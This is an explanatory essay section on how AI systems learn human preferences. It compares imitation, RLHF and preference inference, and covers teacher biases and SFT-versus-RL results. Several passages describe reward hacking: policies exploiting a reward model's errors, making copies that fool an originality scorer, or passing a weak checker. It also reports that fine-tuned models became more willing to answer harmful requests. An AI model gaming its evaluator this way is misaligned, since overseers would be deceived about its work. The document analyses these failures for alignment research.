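Developers can try to measure a person's bias, rather than assume it, by using tasks where they already know what the person wants. They could pay the editor to pick the more accurate of two summaries, check the answers themselves, and learn how much tone affects her choices. They could then correct for that effect in her ordinary picks. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the developers are using knowledge of her goals that they couldn't get from her behaviour alone.

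Rohin Shah and colleagues took this approach in 2019. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, one of their algorithms trains a neural network on reward functions and the behaviour each produced, so that it learns to plan with the same biases as the teacher. Given new behaviour, the algorithm searches for the reward function that would make the network behave the same way. Researchers have not extended it beyond small problems with a limited number of separate situations.

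Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. Part of the network condenses several examples of a person's behaviour, $\tau$, into a description of the task. Another part uses this description to predict the reward of any situation $s$. Training minimises the squared error on situations with known rewards, so with enough data the prediction approaches the average

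$$\hat{r}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s) \mid \tau\,\big]$$

The behaviour doesn't have to be a reasonable attempt at the task. It could be a gesture, if the training data include gestures. The method scored close to the maximum on Rohin Shah and colleagues' test of learning from biased behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor.

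Averaging handles the remaining ambiguity sensibly but does not remove it. Suppose half the editors in the training data like a confident tone and the tone misleads the other half. After a new editor's unchecked picks, the predicted reward is $3a + c$. The careful summary then scores 2.9 and the confident one 2.7, so the machine would write the careful one even though the editor could still be of either kind.

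The inference also depends on people behaving the same way in training as they do later. An editor who knows that somebody will check her answers may be more careful than usual, and the machine would then underestimate her bias. Developers also can't assign somebody's values and then observe how she acts on them, as they can with a goal such as "pick the accurate one".

### Teachers who are still learning

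Some people don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse two models of such a person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their example, someone samples many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. A system that treats every choice as informed will misread her early choices.

In the first case, we assume only that the teacher's average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The system can then do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last. But it can't reliably learn her whole reward function, however long it observes her. If she ends up watching only thrillers, her choices may never show whether she prefers comedies or documentaries.

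In the second model, she follows the exponential rule, and her estimates of how much she likes each kind of film approach the truth. The system can then learn the whole reward function by counting the films she watches. If she watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and $\beta = 1$, it estimates that thrillers are worth $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ more to her than comedies, and comedies $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the counts less as she watches more. Unlike in the first model, her persistent noise provides information, as it did in the comparisons that Skalse and colleagues analysed.

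### Teachers who aren't paying attention

Xing studies the editor's problem more directly, with a teacher model in which attention varies from one comparison to the next. The log-odds that she picks one option over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better the option would seem to her after full consideration, $\beta$ measures her attention to this pair, and $\eta$ is any tendency unrelated to quality, such as favouring the first answer. An even split between two summaries may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two cases alike.

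More data can't separate reward, attention and bias, because for any reward function and any levels of attention, we can set the bias for each pair to $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$ and reproduce the choices exactly. Even if we know $\beta$ and there is no bias, we need more comparisons when attention is low. When a preference is weak, the number needed to tell which option is better is roughly proportional to $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so halving the editor's attention roughly quadruples it.

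Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice C's faults more easily when it is next to B. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%.

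No set of scores can reproduce those three percentages. Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, excluding ties. Inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess was statistically significant but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It may come from pooling votes from people with different tastes, so this is only weak evidence for the attention model.

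Response times may help to show why a vote was close. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but its response time gave a little. Developers could easily record how long the editor spends on each pair. But judging bars is much simpler than judging summaries, and a quick pick could mean either that the answer was obvious or that the editor didn't read carefully.

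### Whether there is anything to find

Every method in this section assumes that the teacher has a reward function, even if she pursues it badly or is still discovering it. This may be false, because people sometimes make up their opinions on the spot. In the discussion under Armstrong's 2016 post, Wei Dai wrote that assistance games might be enough if people had well-defined values and were irrational in predictable ways, and if researchers solved some other technical problems. He worried that some researchers believed people were actually like this. In his view, most people don't know what their values are or how to find out, and many wrongly think they do.

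One commenter, who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning, replied that such methods are meant to learn narrower, shorter-term preferences rather than all of a person's values. Machines could then help people with their work, including the work of thinking about what they value. This is a good answer for tasks like the editor's, since she can want an accurate summary by noon without having settled views on ethics. Dai responded that AI helps most with activities we understand well, such as calculation and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, so people might gain great power before they knew what to do with it. Christiano thought that AI's effects would be less uneven than Dai expected, and that researchers should treat the problem Dai raised as separate from keeping AI systems under control.

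Christiano also reported a more ambitious reply, which he tentatively attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People may not have settled values, but they do have preferences about how to think through moral questions. A machine could learn to deliberate in a way that people endorse, and then carry out that deliberation. People would not need a complete set of values in advance. But the machine would have to infer which ways of thinking people endorse from what they say and do, and it would need a teacher model to tell their considered views from their mistakes.

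## How the three ways overlap and combine

Preference inference requires a teacher model, and so does the usual method of training on comparisons. Developers who fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula are using a teacher model, even if they don't think of it as one.

### A reward model as a guess about wants

As a teacher model, the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the editor sees everything that matters to her in two summaries and makes only random errors. If developers initially treat all reward functions as equally likely, the scores that make her picks most probable are also the most probable account of what she wants. Fitting a reward model is therefore preference inference with one of the simplest teacher models.

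However, if developers learned that she had been hasty, those inferring her preferences would change the teacher model and fit again. Those treating her feedback as data would see nothing wrong with the score $3a + 2c$, because it already predicts her picks.

### Reinforcement learning as matching a target

RLHF also overlaps with imitation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula for $\pi^*$, the best policy under a KL penalty, as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the score is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. RLHF moves the policy towards this posterior, just as supervised fine-tuning moves it towards the demonstrations, although the two minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the same mathematics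 justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate distributions that are too hard to compute.

This explains why the penalty is necessary even with a perfect reward model. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, so a model asked for a story would write the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it matches the target, not because it maximises reward. As evidence, they point out that another method, which matches a similar target but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

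The Bayesian view also distinguishes a wrong target from a failure of training to reach the target, two faults that look alike from outside. If the target favours overconfident summaries, a better training algorithm will produce more of them. Developers can sometimes reach a target without training. For example, to get a chatbot that never swears but is otherwise unchanged, they can discard every answer that contains a swear word and sample again.

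The equivalence describes where training would end, but developers often stop earlier. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), stopping early often has much the same effect as an explicit KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view doesn't yet explain how reward grows with divergence during real training runs, and that it gives little help with choosing settings.

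### Imitating the chosen answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, go further and derive the reward model itself from imitation. They start with a policy of the same form as $\pi^*$, with $\beta = 1$, and clone the answers that people chose. Apart from a constant, the loss for one chosen answer $y_w$ is

$$-\hat{r}(x, y_w) + \log \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x, y)}$$

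The sum covers every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. Xiao and colleagues replace it with an average over just the chosen answer and the rejected one, $y_l$. This gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, apart from another constant. The reinforcement learning step then distils the resulting policy into a network that can write answers directly, so on this account both stages of RLHF are imitation.

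The approximation matters, though, because a reward model imitates how the editor chooses within a pair, not the collection of summaries she chose. Suppose she always prefers summary A to B and B to C, and compares each pair equally often. A wins two thirds of the comparisons and B wins one third, so a policy cloned from the winners would write B a third of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss also uses the fact that B always loses to A, so it keeps pushing their scores apart, and a policy trained on those scores would write A almost every time.

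### What happens to the teacher's mistakes

The three ways still differ in how they treat the teacher's mistakes. Suppose 10% of the editor's own summaries overstate a finding. A perfect imitator also overstates findings 10% of the time. Suppose this imitator is then used as the reference policy, and the reward learned from the editor's hurried comparisons is one point higher for overstated summaries than for accurate ones. With $\beta = 0.25$, training multiplies the odds of overstatement by $e^4 \approx 55$, which raises its share to 86%. If the machine instead infers that she dislikes overstatement and scores it one point lower, training divides the odds by the same factor, and the share falls to 0.2%.

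So imitation copies her mistake, feedback as data rewards it, and preference inference discounts it. The discount depends on the machine's model of the teacher. A machine that wrongly treats all strong claims as mistakes would also remove the ones the article supports.

### When an inferred reward becomes a supervisor

Preference inference can also turn back into feedback as data. Christiano argued in 2016 that if developers infer a reward function and train a policy on it, the reward function is in effect a direct supervisor and has all of a supervisor's problems. In the copied-picture example, even if the machine correctly infers that the teacher wants original pictures, training still needs something to score each picture for originality, and the policy learns to make copies that the scorer fails to detect.

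In the editor's case, inferring $3a$ instead of $3a + 2c$ closes the judgement gap. But the machine must still estimate $a$ for every new summary, and a policy trained against those estimates will find summaries where they are too high, which reopens the prediction gap. The teacher's behaviour helps little here, because it provides little information about situations far from those she encounters.

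Christiano thought it might be possible to solve this by defining the reward over states of the world rather than over records of what the learner did. An agent that knows it copied a picture would then give the result a low value, even if no observer could tell it was a copy. This seems to require an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world, and he wasn't sure the most effective learning methods would work that way. Without a solution, he considered direct supervision more promising than IRL.

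His argument is strongest against the common practice of fitting one reward function and optimising it hard. It has less force against a learner that keeps several candidate reward functions and avoids actions they score differently, like the robots that went around the lava. But if every candidate relies on the same faulty originality detector, they will all score the copy alike, and the learner won't avoid it.

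### Why go through a reward model at all?

Given these equivalences, it is unclear what a separate reward model adds. It learns only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the answers that a policy samples during training add no new judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons end at the same policy under two ideal conditions. The policy and the reward model must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum. The result holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover.

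Fitting a reward model first helps in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models on human comparisons of summaries and had GPT-4o judge the results. They used direct preference optimisation for both methods and changed only the data. The "offline" version trained on the human comparisons. The "online" version sampled 25 summaries for each prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. The online version did better. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, with no new human data.

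They then tested possible explanations:

- Perhaps extra samples make the search for a good policy easier. But nearly tripling the training data with more prompts made almost no difference.
- Perhaps reward models benefit from more varied comparisons. But an online round still improved the offline policy when every comparison came from a single model's summaries.
- Perhaps reward models generalise better to new answers. They did, but they also predicted ordinary held-out comparisons better than a policy used as a reward model could, although both started from the same network and the same data. That difference itself needs explaining.

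Their hypothesis is that judging behavior is easier to learn than producing it. In a maze, for example, a few comparisons are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning a policy directly requires seeing the right turn at every junction. If training finds simple rules more easily than complicated ones, the reward model will learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning can then find the right turns. Learning a reward model first would help because it limits the search to policies that are best by some simple standard.

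A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries takes relatively little capacity. This support is indirect, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against its rivals. If they are right, the detour through a reward model should help less where judging is as hard as producing, as with a bare yes-or-no question. Their hypothesis also covers only what a network can learn from judgements, not whether the judgements are right. A reward model would easily learn the editor's fondness for a confident tone, because it is a very simple rule.

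### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

A larger set of experiments compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on demonstrations. The best-known slogan from this work is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, with an automatic checker supplying the reward. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and was then tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right".

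The table shows performance under the new rules, as the share of card problems solved or navigation steps chosen correctly.

| Task | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

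Reinforcement learning improved performance under rules the model hadn't trained on, though only by three or four points in the card game. Fine-tuning made that performance worse every time. The model still needed some fine-tuning first, because otherwise its output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

Later studies mostly attribute the failure to the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced it in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then gave the models new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones. For instance, a model told to write "1" for up got credit for writing "up". The models now scored nearly as well as in training, so they could still solve the puzzles but were not following the new instructions. The instructions had never changed during training,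 so the models could do well in training without using them.

Varying the instructions during training largely restored performance under unfamiliar instructions. One variation replaced the four directions with random words and explained each word in the prompt. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the training examples.

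To prepare the models for harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues added demonstrations with written reasoning, and report that fine-tuning then matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the reasoning came from a model that had practised each task by reinforcement learning against an automatic checker. The result shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning has discovered, but leaves open whether imitation could have discovered it.

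Training time also affects how well a model generalizes. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. A larger model wrote the solutions, and an automatic checker removed those with wrong answers. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was better at mathematics, only slightly better at other subjects, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44% to 63%, and it followed instructions better than before training. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 problems worked better than one pass over 20,000.

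Weaker models gained much less and mainly copied the length of the solutions. Training on a different, poorer set of mathematics solutions cut the 14-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems from 38% to 20%. Even successful training made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Fine-tuning can therefore generalise, but not always in ways developers want.

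### What each method forgets

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning helps models keep old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much worse they became at others. Reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, caused no noticeable losses. Fine-tuning caused large losses, even when the model trained on correct answers it had produced before training began. A lower learning rate reduced the losses, but the model learned less of the new task.

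The important factor was that the model trained on its own current answers. Fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty, the obvious explanation, made little difference in most cases.

A simplified model suggests why. It treats the policy as a probability distribution with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Fine-tuning penalises the policy for missing any of the target answers, so the policy spreads out to cover them and takes some probability from the old peak. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the policy already gives, so it can move the new peak into place and leave the old one alone. In a simulation, the fine-tuned policy lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the old peak, while reinforcement learning kept that peak largely intact. But when the policy had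 only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning did.

Even a teacher who is always right can cause forgetting. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyse a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in $M$ ways, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". A teacher uses expression $i$ with probability $\rho_i$. If the classifier starts with no preference between expressions, one average step of fine-tuning changes the weights for $i$, in directions that have nothing to do with the right answer, by

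$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho_i - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the average prompt of the new task. The change is zero if the teacher uses every expression equally often. Otherwise the classifier learns to link the teacher's style to features of the prompts, and this can tip it towards wrong answers on an older task. A reward for correctness ignores style, so it produces no such drift. Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions fine-tuning must cause some errors on the old task, while reinforcement learning causes none.

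Their proof covers a very simple classifier and assumes that the reward is accurate, whether a person or a program supplies it. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons may be inaccurate. The editor's reward model, for example, would reward a confident tone, so reinforcement learning would teach style too. Chu's, Lin's and Chen's experiments have a similar limitation, because a program decided what was right. They show the advantages of practising against a reliable checker, but are much weaker evidence about practising against a prediction of human approval.

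### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Developers can combine demonstrations with comparisons, and a person can show in one demonstration what might otherwise take many comparisons to convey. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) first trained a policy to imitate an expert's play. They then fitted a reward model to both demonstrations and comparisons and used it to improve the policy. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

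In the usual sequence for language models, demonstrations shape the starting policy but the reward model learns only from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use both kinds of data to fit the reward. They choose the reward function $\hat{r}$ that maximises

$$w\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_{\hat{r}}(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_w) - \hat{r}(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

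where $\pi_{\hat{r}}$ is the best policy for $\hat{r}$ under a KL penalty, and $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count. With $w = 0$ this reduces to ordinary RLHF. With $w$ above zero, the first term is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It raises the score of each demonstration relative to what the current policy would write, so in effect the editor's own summary wins a comparison against the machine's.

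Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor. The method needs more computation, because the policy and the reward have to keep adjusting to each other. It also assumes that one reward function explains both how the teacher works and how she judges. If the editor checks sources when she writes but not when she compares, she will favour accuracy in her own summaries but confidence in the ones she picks. The fitted reward will then be a compromise that depends on $w$, since nothing in the formula identifies the hurried picks as the mistake.

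### A training pipeline, stage by stage

Language model training now usually combines several ways of learning in sequence. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides the work after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning against a program. With pretraining included, the stages are:

1. **Pretraining.** This is imitation of everybody who wrote the training text.
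2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** This is imitation of a chosen teacher, either a person or another model, and mostly teaches the form of an answer.
3. **Preference tuning.** This is feedback as data, with or without a separate reward model. The policy usually stays tied to the model from stage 2, so the result is an imitator adjusted by people's judgements.
4. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** A program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. This is none of the three ways, because developers have gone back to writing the goal down.

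When the task is summarization, a program in the last stage could check that every name and number in the summary also appears in the article. The summary's tone wouldn't affect this check, but a summary without any names or numbers would pass.

The order has a practical reason. A popular algorithm for the last stage, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's:

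$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Fine-tuning the model first makes it more likely that some answers are right. Verma's reinforcement learning stalled on real software bugs that were too hard for a 14-billion-parameter model, so he turned to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model again guides the training.

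The teacher need not be a person at any stage after pretraining. Verma's pipeline trains a web-browsing agent first to imitate recorded runs by Claude, then by direct preference optimisation on the verdicts of automated guardrails, and finally through practice in a browser. This standard sequence does not include explicit models of how a teacher errs, and assistance games remain a separate line of research.

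### The three ways side by side

| | Imitation | Feedback as data | Preference inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs from the teacher** | Demonstrations, preferably including recoveries from mistakes | Judgements of the learner's work, with new ones as the learner changes | Any informative behaviour, plus evidence of how it came about, such as whether she checked |
| **Assumes** | The teacher does the task well, and the learner has the skill and information to copy her | The teacher can recognise good work, and the reward model stays accurate on the answers that training produces | The teacher has fairly stable wants, and the teacher model is roughly right about her errors |
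| **Does with her mistakes** | Copies them | Rewards them | Discounts those that the teacher model covers |
| **Typically fails by** | Drifting into unfamiliar situations, inventing what the teacher knew, or relying on the wrong cue | Overoptimisation, flattery, or answers that are convincing but wrong | Treating a mistake as a wish, or a wish as a mistake |
| **What detects the failure** | Letting the learner act and measuring the results, since held-out demonstrations can look fine | Fresh judgements for the prediction gap, and checks against facts for the judgement gap | Tests where developers already know what the teacher wants, since a wrong teacher model can predict her well |
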